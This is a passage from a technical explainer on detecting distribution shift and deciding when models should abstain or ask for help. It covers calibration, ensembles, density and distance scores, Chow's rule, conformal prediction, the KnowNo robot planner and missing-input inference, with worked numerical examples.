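ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

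where n_b is the number of examples in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 93% are right, and 400 with 75% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.2 percentage points. Most of it comes from the less confident answers, so evaluators should look at the separate bins as well as the total.

A low calibration error does not make a score useful for finding mistakes. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut gives the reverse example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. It is miscalibrated, yet a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. (Language models tuned for chat resemble this second model somewhat, in that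 their probabilities are poorly calibrated but still help to predict which answers are right.)

Calibration also depends on the distribution. Evaluators need labels to measure it, so before deployment they can usually measure it only under p0. In the rubbish-bin example, the detector's confidence stays the same in the new city while its accuracy falls.

By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to improve neural networks' uncertainty estimates. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of these methods under distributional shift. They measured how the accuracy and calibration of existing Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods changed as the data moved away from the training distribution. This matters because people most need confidence estimates when the data has shifted, and good calibration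 on the original data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers train the networks in an ensemble separately, often from different random starting points, so the networks' outputs may differ on inputs where the training data don't determine the answer.

The standard measure of their disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero for a certain answer and one bit for an even choice between two. With M networks, where p^m is the prediction of network m and p̄ is the average prediction,

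H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p^m) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and what remains is the epistemic part. The table applies the formula to two networks that estimate the probability of a pedestrian.

| The two estimates | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
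| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average estimate is 50% in both of the first two rows, so the total is the same and only the split distinguishes them. The split suggests that more data might help in the second row but not in the first. The third row is the dangerous one if the input is foreign, because the networks may share a mistake.

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn et al., 2018) explains why disagreement between ensemble members is unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Ensembles approximate Bayesian neural networks, which average over the weight settings that fit the training data. Those settings all suit inputs from the training distribution p0, but the data don't determine how they handle other kinds of input. A vision system trained in cities might therefore make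 confident, wrong or erratic predictions on a country road, even if it represents the uncertainty about its weights well.

Li and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data it would reach zero, even though foreign inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this by training a Bayesian final layer to classify images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting foreign images, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

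Their argument is strongest for simple models like that final layer, where data about familiar images determine the model's behaviour on every input. An ideal learner with a more flexible model would stay uncertain where it had no data, as in Young's coin example. However, Young also found that real ensembles often do not stay uncertain in such cases.

### Distance to the training examples

Another approach ignores the model's answer and checks whether the input resembles the training data. Comparing raw pixels works badly, since moving a camera slightly changes nearly all of them. Researchers instead use the features e(x), a list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

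d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance takes this variation into account. If the features vary independently, a displacement of 5 adds 25 to the distance along a feature with variance 1, but only 0.25 along one with variance 100.

This score can flag an input that the classifier labels confidently, if the input's features lie far from every class. It misses inputs from outside the training distribution whose features resemble those of a training class. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two animals' features largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance got an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance.

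To find out how much of this failure a better distance measure could fix, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector never has the foreign images, so the result is roughly the best that a detector could do with those features, though a more complicated classifier might do somewhat better. Even this classifier made errors on the harder image sets. With features from the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, its AUC was still more than five percentage points below perfect.

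Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average. But the researchers needed the foreign images to choose those directions, and directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

Plaut uses spots on X-rays to illustrate the underlying difficulty. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so it makes sense to treat them as close together. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size would be misleading, and a good encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. Plaut considers it an open question whether existing detection methods compute distances in a suitable encoding.

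### Density under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, p0(x), without labels. The natural score is the density it assigns to an input, and a low density suggests that the input is unfamiliar. This score seems to avoid the weakness of the others, since the model has to learn what whole images look like, not just what separates cats from dogs.

Generative models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. In the best-known case, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Nalisnick and colleagues, concludes that comparing densities alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. For one class of models,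 the paper's analysis implies that the problem would persist whatever values the parameters took. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images more than their content. The paper also notes that other measures and changed training procedures can make generative models useful detectors.

Li and colleagues argue that the score itself is flawed. Suppose that each input is a single number, that familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and that new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives low density to numbers far from 0 on either side, and its AUC is about 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives lower density to larger numbers, and its AUC is about 0.92. The terrible model detects new inputs better because its density happens to fall in the direction of the new data.

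They found the same pattern in features from ImageNet photos. As they deliberately degraded a density model, it got steadily better at detecting foreign images. Density also depends on how the data are represented. For example, storing brightness on a logarithmic scale changes the density of every image but not what the image shows.

### A trained abstention class

If a classifier has no way to answer "neither", its developers can add one. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, gave a classifier with K classes an extra class, K + 1, and trained it on a large, unsorted collection of other images labelled with that class. Training minimises

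average of −log p_y(x) over familiar examples + average of −log p_(K+1)(x) over the other images

where y is the correct class. In use, the system abstains when p_(K+1)(x) reaches a chosen threshold.

The familiar training images came from CIFAR-10, and the foreign ones were 100,000 images from a broad collection. The foreign test images came from sources not used in training. With the threshold set to catch 95% of scene pictures, the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of the familiar images, compared with 12.1% for outlier exposure, an older method that trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given a foreign image. The advantage was less dependable in harder cases. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the foreign ones were house numbers, the two methods wrongly flagged 40% and 43% of the familiar images.

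The method assumes that the collected outliers resemble those the model will encounter later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "neither" class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training with two outlier classes is a much harsher test than training with 100,000 varied images, so the experiment is better evidence of how the method fails than of how often.

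Outlier exposure can also harm the classifier. In another of their tests, it improved detection on most sets of images with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered pictures of the known classes, for which one of the known labels was still correct.

### Responding only to changes that matter for the task

A score for how far a robot's model can be trusted should stay the same when a corridor is repainted but change when an unfamiliar obstacle appears. McAllister and colleagues built such a score for a small car that predicts collisions from camera images. Their method translates an unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking ones and checks whether the predictions for these agree.

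They first train a variational autoencoder on the training images. This is a generative model with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an image. They also train a Bayesian network to predict collisions from an image and a planned sequence of steering actions. When the car is in use, the method has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the new image x* into a probability distribution over z, and the system draws several samples from it.
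2. The decoder turns each sample into an image x that resembles the training images.
3. The collision predictor processes each of these images, using varying weights w to represent the uncertainty about its own parameters.
4. The system takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the predicted times to collision, and asks for help if μ − βσ is below two seconds. A larger β makes it more cautious.

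In one formula, with y for a collision, A for the planned actions and "data" for the training data,

p(y | x*, A) = ∫∫∫ p(y | x, A, w) · p(w | data) · p(x | z) · p(z | x*) dw dx dz

When only the wall colour is new, the decoded images may show walls of various colours, but the corridor keeps the same shape and the predictions agree. An unfamiliar traffic cone has no exact counterpart in the training images, so the decoded images can differ in ways that affect the predicted collision. Suppose that μ is 4 seconds in both cases and β is 2. With a σ of 0.3 seconds for the wall, μ − βσ is 3.4 seconds and the car drives on. With a σ of 1.5 seconds for the cone, it is 1 second and the car asks for help.

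In simulation, the method did better than any of the collision predictors alone when textures were new. It also did better with new obstacles when the car drove itself most of the time. For a real remote-controlled car, the researchers trained the system on data from one building and tested it on data from another. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

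| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density score only | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network with translated images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with translated images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

Asking for help at random half of the time should avert about half of the crashes, and the density score did worse than that. Unusual images were evidently a poor guide to danger in that building. The translated images helped by only about two points, and the gain disappeared when the car drove itself 90% of the time. At that level, using an ensemble instead of a single network made far more difference. All of the figures assume that a person who is asked for help always prevents the crash.

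The method depends on the encoder, which has been trained only on familiar images but has to interpret unfamiliar ones. McAllister and colleagues expect it to filter out whatever varied little in training. This removes irrelevant details such as the colour of a ceiling, but it could presumably also remove an unfamiliar obstacle, and then the predictions would all show a clear path. McAllister and colleagues tested for such problems and found the score useful in practice. They claim no guarantee, and knew of no other method that offered one for neural networks on realistic images.

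Pohland and Tomlin look for the part of an image that lowers the competency score. One of their two most promising methods measures how sensitive the score is to each region. The other hides a region and checks how badly an autoencoder fills it in. A robot might reasonably continue if the unfamiliar region is a wall, but a strange object in its path would be a reason to stop.

### Why no detector works for every shift

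Li and colleagues conclude that the standard methods answer the wrong question. The largest probability measures uncertainty about which known label is right, and the feature distance measures how atypical the features are. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. By Bayes's rule, the odds that it did are

P(new | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | new) / p0(x)] × [P(new) / P(familiar)]

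Training data can be used to estimate p0(x), but p(x | new) describes inputs that nobody has collected yet. Without some assumption about those inputs, the ratio can take any value.

In the bell-curve example, suppose a detector may raise false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. If it flags every number above 1.645, it catches 64% of new inputs centred on 2, but almost none of those centred on −2. If it flags numbers beyond 1.96 on either side, it catches about 52% in both cases. But if the new inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two-sided detector catches fewer than one in 10,000.

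The same reasoning applies to any detector that accepts at least some familiar inputs. If a deployment contained only the inputs it accepts, the distribution would have changed, but the detector would never raise an alarm. Such a shift might be harmless, for example if it only removed the blurred photos. It becomes harmful if the correct answers also change, which can't be detected from the inputs alone, as with the rubbish bins.

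Every detector that works therefore relies on an assumption about which inputs may appear. Distance scores depend on new inputs having unfamiliar features, ensembles depend on the networks disagreeing about those inputs, and an abstention class depends on the inputs resembling the collected outliers. These assumptions are often reasonable, which is why the methods do well on many benchmarks, but developers should be able to say which one they are making.

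Li and colleagues call the use of ordinary classifiers to detect out-of-distribution inputs "fundamentally flawed". This is fair if the aim is to identify where an input came from. For safety, it matters more whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and uncertainty about the label is directly relevant to that. Their criticism is strongest when the input belongs to no known class, because then every answer the classifier can give is wrong and a confident one is dangerous.

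Li and colleagues also point out a conflict between detecting a shift and coping with it. Engineers design networks to give the same answer when an image is noisy or comes from another hospital's scanner. The better they succeed, the less anyone can tell from the network's outputs that the scanner has changed. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want detection or robustness, and add that training on a broad range of classes generally helps detection but does not remove the limit.

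### Asking for help when the coin has moved

Most detection benchmarks use single images from classes clearly unlike the training data. The moved coin in CoinRun is a subtler change, and the agent has to notice it while acting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the test, Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Agents with more varied training ran past the coin less often. Developers can only train for changes they foresee, so later researchers studied whether an agent could ask for help instead.

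In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent in the usual way and an expert agent on levels with the coin moved. The first agent asked the expert for an action at any step where a score crossed a threshold. The researchers compared different scores at equal rates of asking over 1,000 levels.

Five scores used the agent's probabilities for its actions, such as the highest probability. All five did better than never asking, but clearly worse than asking at random with a fixed probability at each step. With these scores, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin. The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores each observation by its distance from that point. Applied to the agent's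 internal features, it only matched random asking.

To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies directly on the moved-coin levels, which a real developer could not do. The policy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that received the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all, because the agent had learned to run to the wall and did not need to see the coin to do that. No score computed from such features can respond to the coin.

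Czempin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with some changes, and Plaut, a co-author, reports the results. Once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. The random baseline now decided once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The researchers compared the largest action probability, the largest logit, disagreement within an ensemble, and SVDD on raw images and on internal features. They also included a rule called Heuristic, which asks with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what the agent observes.

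The ensemble and both forms of SVDD did no better than the random baseline, perhaps because the change is so subtle. The two best methods were the largest action probability and Heuristic.

Heuristic succeeds because it in effect treats a task that takes too long as a sign of trouble. The agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, so the chance that it has asked is 39% after 50 steps and above 99% after 500. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, so an agent that stands at the wall without it will almost certainly ask in the end.

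The largest probability did better in the later study than in the 2024 experiment, where it lost to random requests at every step, partly because the later study used a baseline that was easier to beat. The random requests in the 2024 experiment were essentially what the later study calls Heuristic. Late requests were probably also more useful in the later study, because the expert took over for the rest of the level and could walk back from the wall and fetch the coin.

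Late requests work in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wall were a cliff, a request made on arrival would come too late. Plaut acknowledges this limit for Heuristic and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, testing 23 methods for deciding when to ask an expert for help in 19 game and robot-simulation environments. No method was consistently the best. All fell well short of policies trained with access to the expert and the test conditions, and the researchers attribute the gap to the simple kind of policy the methods use.

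## Choosing when to rely on the model and when to abstain

To act on a score, a system needs a threshold. On one side of it, the system uses the model's answer, and on the other it abstains and passes the input to a person or a fallback policy. The best threshold depends on how bad errors are compared with abstentions, and it can change when conditions change.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L and an abstention costs A. If the model's chance of error on input x is e(x), using its answer has an expected cost of e(x) · L. Abstaining costs A whatever the input, so it is cheaper when

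e(x) · L > A, or equivalently e(x) > A/L.

Chow's rule, from work published in 1957 and 1970, gives the chance of error above which a model should abstain. If a wrong reading of an X-ray costs a hospital 100 units and a radiologist's reading costs 10, the model should hand a radiologist every X-ray on which its chance of error is above 10%.

Radiologists make mistakes too, so A has to include the expected loss from their errors. The 10 units might consist of 4 for the radiologist's time and 6 for a 6% chance of an error with a loss of 100 units. If overwork doubled the radiologist's error rate, A would rise to 16, and the hospital should then let the model answer more often.

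When some errors are worse than others, each answer needs its own confidence threshold. Suppose a missed pneumonia carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 5 and an abstention 2, and let r be the probability of pneumonia. The average penalty is 100r for answering "no" and 5(1 − r) for answering "yes". The policy with the lowest average penalty is to answer "no" when r is below 2%, "yes" when it is above 60%, and to abstain in between. The model therefore needs 98% confidence to clear a patient but only 60% to flag one.

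The rule requires e(x) to be correct in the conditions where the model is used. If e(x) is 5% when the true chance of error is 20%, the hospital in the first example will use an answer with an expected cost of 20 when it could have abstained at a cost of 10. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers without data from the new conditions cannot set the threshold optimally in this way.

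### Error against the share of inputs answered

Developers who cannot put numbers on the costs can still compare the available trade-offs. They take a labelled test set and sort it from the most to the least trusted input. For each possible threshold, they calculate coverage, which is the share of inputs the model would answer, and the error rate among those answers. Plotting error rate against coverage gives a curve. The table shows three points on such a curve for an invented test set of 1,000 inputs, with the costs from the first hospital example.

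| Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 5,500 |
| 80% | 32 | 4% | 5,200 |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |

The right-hand end of the curve, at 100% coverage, is the model's ordinary error rate. A useless score gives a flat line at that height, because the rejected inputs are no harder than the accepted ones. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors last, so the curve would stay at zero up to 90% coverage. An accurate model can have a low curve even if the score is useless, so the fair comparison is with the curve's own right-hand end.

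The error rate at a given coverage is an average over all answered inputs, so it understates the error rate on the last ones added. Going from 80% to 100% coverage adds 200 answers, of which 68 (34%) are wrong. This is far above the 10% error rate at which the model should abstain under Chow's rule. The 300 answers added between 50% and 80% coverage include 27 errors (9%), which is just low enough to make them worth giving. Of the three thresholds, the one at 80% coverage therefore has the lowest total loss.

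The curves for two scores can cross, with one score better at low coverage and the other at high coverage, so developers should compare them near the coverage they intend to use. Before deployment, developers can usually measure the curve only under the old conditions, as with calibration.

### Accepting unfamiliar inputs where the model is still competent

A hospital with a new scanner would have to abstain on nearly every X-ray if it rejected all out-of-distribution inputs. Müller and colleagues instead try to accept unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier is likely to be right. Their "competence region" is the set of inputs whose "incompetence" score is below a chosen threshold.

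They trained classifiers on all but one of the sources in an image collection and tested them on the remaining one. For example, they trained on photos, art and sketches and tested on cartoons. In one illustration, the classifier was right on all nine of the cartoons that scored as most familiar, but on only two of the nine least familiar. The full study combined nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 such tasks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

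The table gives median results for two scores. Deep-KNN measures the distance to nearby training examples in the network's features, and the other is the largest class probability. PACS is the collection with the cartoons, OfficeHome shows everyday objects, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photos from cameras at different locations.

| Collection and score | Accuracy gained by abstaining (points) | Accuracy compared with familiar images (points) | Share answered |
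|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, Deep-KNN | +11 | 0 | 66% |
| PACS, largest probability | +7 | −4 | 84% |
| OfficeHome, Deep-KNN | +8 | −13 | 82% |
| OfficeHome, largest probability | +8 | −12 | 84% |
| Terra Incognita, Deep-KNN | +32 | −8 | 37% |
| Terra Incognita, largest probability | +4 | −38 | 85% |

Abstaining nearly always helped, but it often left accuracy well below the level on familiar images. A threshold set on old data can fail on new data. On the wildlife photos, with the largest predicted probability as the confidence score, the classifier still answered 85% of the time even though its accuracy had collapsed.

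Müller and colleagues also tried to choose the threshold by accuracy. They used familiar data to learn how the chance of error rises with the score, then accepted only inputs whose predicted accuracy was at least as high as the model's usual accuracy on familiar data. With ViM, a score that uses both features and logits, this method kept accuracy at that level in most cases but accepted few inputs. With the largest logit as the score, it often failed, including on the wildlife photos. In a few cases, the learned relation between score and error did not hold for the new source.

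Classifiers trained for robustness were no more accurate within their competence regions than classifiers trained in the ordinary way. The choice of score mattered more when the researchers added images of unknown classes, which made up as much as a quarter of the test set. ViM and Deep-KNN then raised accuracy more than the largest probability or logit did, which were worse at excluding those images.

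### Rare unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

The share of alarms that are false depends on both the detector and how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, 1% of which are out-of-distribution, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
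| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms (16%) are correct. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about 197 hours. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 84% of the time, which makes it tempting to stop looking closely. If reviewers dismissed one in ten of the correct alarms, they would let through 95 more unfamiliar inputs, nearly twice as many as the detector missed.

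The alarms can be useful even though few of them are correct. Suppose the model is always wrong on unfamiliar inputs and always right on familiar ones, and the costs are again 100 for an error and 10 for a review. Trusting the model on a flagged input then has an expected cost of 16, so reviewing it is better. If only 0.1% of inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 5,090 alarms, of which 95 would be correct. The expected cost of ignoring an alarm would be about 1.9, and a review would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 540.

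Benchmarks rarely show this effect. Thulasidasan and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar test images, and the AUC they report does not depend on the proportions. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of familiar inputs to under 1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs.

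### Guaranteed detection of unknown categories

Developers usually set the threshold on familiar data, which controls false alarms but leaves the number of missed unfamiliar inputs unknown. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), by Liu, Garrepalli, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and colleagues, presents a way to control the misses. The paper considers a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples to track environmental change. The classifier would mistake specimens of species it has never seen for familiar ones, so scientists want an alarm for, say, 95% of these specimens.

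The method needs a clean sample that contains only known species, and an unlabelled sample from the field in which a share α of the specimens belongs to unknown species. An anomaly detector scores both. Write F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) for the share of known, mixed and unknown specimens that score at or below t. The field sample is a mixture, so

F_m(t) = (1 − α) F₀(t) + α F_a(t), and therefore F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α) F₀(t)] / α.

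F_a(t) is the share of unknown specimens that a threshold of t would miss, and the formula gives it without any labelled examples of unknown specimens. If α is 10%, and 90% of the clean sample and 81.5% of the field sample score below t, then F_a(t) = (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 5%. The algorithm picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within the limit, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

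Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If chance had raised the field figure from 81.5% to 82.5%, the estimated miss rate would have been 15%. To be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5 percentage points above the target, the theorem behind the guarantee therefore requires about 315,000 specimens in each sample when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%. Liu and colleagues found that these numbers are much larger than necessary in practice, but detection can still miss the target when samples are small. An earlier version of the paper, *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), reports tests on artificial data with a detection target of 98%. Average detection was 71% with 100 examples per sample and an α of 1%, and 97.5% with 10,000 examples and an α of 10%.

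The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A poor anomaly detector can still meet the detection target, but only with a very low threshold. Across six standard data sets, the 2022 method wrongly flagged from 0.06% to 85% of known examples.

Users also have to supply α. An overestimate keeps the guarantee valid, provided that unknown specimens tend to score higher than known ones, but it can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by up to one percentage point, detection rose by at most 4.7 points while false alarms rose by as much as 24.6. An underestimate can void the guarantee. Several estimators of α worked well in the tests when there was enough data, but the samples alone cannot provide a safe upper limit without further assumptions, because some unknown species may score exactly like known ones. Someone who knows the streams has to supply that limit.

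The guarantee also assumes that future unknown specimens come from the same distribution as those in the field sample, though they may become more or less common. Interviewed in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018), Dietterich suggests that cars driving on highways around the world could supply such a sample. The sample would include strange objects already on the roads, but not a kind of vehicle that goes on sale later. Liu and colleagues say that this form of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs that the detector misses.

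### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

1. Developers collect N labelled examples that the model has not trained on, called the calibration set.
2. For each example they compute a score s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct answer). A high score means that the model did badly.
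3. They choose an acceptable miss rate ε and sort the scores. The threshold q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new input, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration examples and an ε of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.55 and another 0.35, the set contains both, and the system can treat a set with more than one answer as a reason to abstain.

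The proof starts by adding the new example to the other 99. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new example's score has the same chance of taking each of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct answer is in the set. Ties can only raise this chance. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

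This 90% is an average over all inputs. If 95% of inputs are day images, the sets might contain the right answer for 93% of day images and only 33% of night images. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets that contain a single answer. If 15% of all sets miss the right answer, half of all sets contain a single answer, and all the misses occur among those, then 30% of the single answers are wrong.

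Shift breaks exchangeability. If the system in the example moves to a city where half of the images are taken at night, coverage falls from 90% to 63%, although the model performs as before on each kind of image.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks when more than one plan remains

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. If their system, KnowNo, is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, it should ask which one the person means.

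The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as the scores. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. Conformal prediction with 400 calibration examples removes the unlikely options. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. The researchers tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

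Tasks with several steps need more care, because the robot's actions affect what it sees next and errors add up. If each of five steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

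Researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, then counted each method's requests for help on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food on a table, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
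|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo chose the right plan at about the guaranteed rate and asked for help less often than Simple Set. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks, so it needed a person close by. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of the tasks against a target of 85%, because the guarantee assumes the robot sees the objects correctly and can carry out the step it chose. The guarantee also assumes the person always answers correctly.

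The main model was Google's PaLM 2, and the requests for help reflect what language models could do in 2023. The method adapts to a weaker model by asking for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the planner was still right 87% of the time in the kitchen scenarios (run without the robot), but it asked for help in 86% of them. Asking the model whether it was certain worked well at some success rates, but did not let users choose the rate.

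### Repairing the guarantee after a shift

The guarantee covers only scenarios like those in the calibration set, so it no longer holds if the robot moves to a different kind of home. The most direct way to restore it is to calibrate again with examples from the new home. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is little work for one robot, but somebody has to repeat it after each important change, and until then the robot works without a guarantee.

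Importance weighting can reuse the old examples under covariate shift. For example, a system might have 100 calibration images, 95 from the day and 5 from the night, but now work half by day and half by night. As in the earlier pedestrian example, each day image gets a weight of about 0.53 and each night image a weight of 10, for a total of 100. The method must also include the new input's weight, since its score is unknown. A new night image has a weight of 10, about 9% of the new total of 110. If the permitted miss rate is 5%, the method can keep its guarantee only by returning every possible answer. The system then abstains on all night images until it has more of them to calibrate with.

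Developers who can bound the size of a shift can also build in a margin. Suppose no event differs in probability by more than 5 percentage points between the old and new conditions. Coverage can then fall by at most 5 points, so developers can calibrate a system for 90% if it needs 85%. This margin leads to larger sets and more requests for help, even if no shift occurs. The 5-point limit is an assumption about the correct answers as well as the inputs, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

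If the system learns the right answer soon after each prediction, it can adjust the size of its prediction sets. Suppose the target miss rate is 10%. After each miss the system lowers its working value of ε by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and after each success it raises ε by 0.001. The two adjustments balance when one prediction in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the conditions change. This method suits forecasting electricity demand, where the true figure arrives within hours and a miss is tolerable. A pedestrian detector would have to miss people before it became more cautious, and it may never receive the labels that would reveal the misses.

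## Inferring from inputs with parts missing

Parts of an input often go missing, because lenses get dirty, connections drop and patients miss tests. The rest of the input may still support a useful conclusion. The strength of that conclusion should depend on why a part is missing and what the system puts in its place.

### Why a value is missing

Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera. Glare depends mainly on the time of day and the direction of travel, both of which the car can measure. If glare at that time and in that direction is equally likely whether or not there is an obstacle ahead, the glare is no evidence about obstacles.

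The statistician Donald Rubin analysed this condition in 1976, and statisticians call such values "missing at random". The name is slightly misleading, since glare at sunset is quite predictable. It means that, given everything the system has observed, the chance of a gap does not depend on anything unobserved. Write x_o for the observed parts of the input, x_m for the missing parts, y for the correct answer and m for the pattern of gaps. Then the condition is

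p(m | x_o, x_m, y) = p(m | x_o), which implies p(y | x_o, m) = p(y | x_o).

The second equation allows the system to ignore the reason for the gap and work with what is left.

At night, the glare that blinds a camera may come from the headlights of an oncoming car, so the blindness is evidence that something is there. Glare can also be a sign of an open road, because a lorry ahead could shade the lens from a low sun. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect a disease, so a missing result suggests that the patient seemed well.

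Nobody can tell these cases apart from the blank images alone. To count how often glare and obstacles occurred together, an engineer needs another source of data, such as records of what the car encountered a few seconds later.

### A blind camera and a radar

Suppose an obstacle is present with probability 0.1. A camera reports an obstacle 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. For a radar, the figures are 80% and 10%. The two sensors make their errors independently, both when there is an obstacle and when there isn't. The radar now reports an obstacle, but the camera gives no reading.

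If the camera's report is missing at random, the calculation needs only the prior and the radar:

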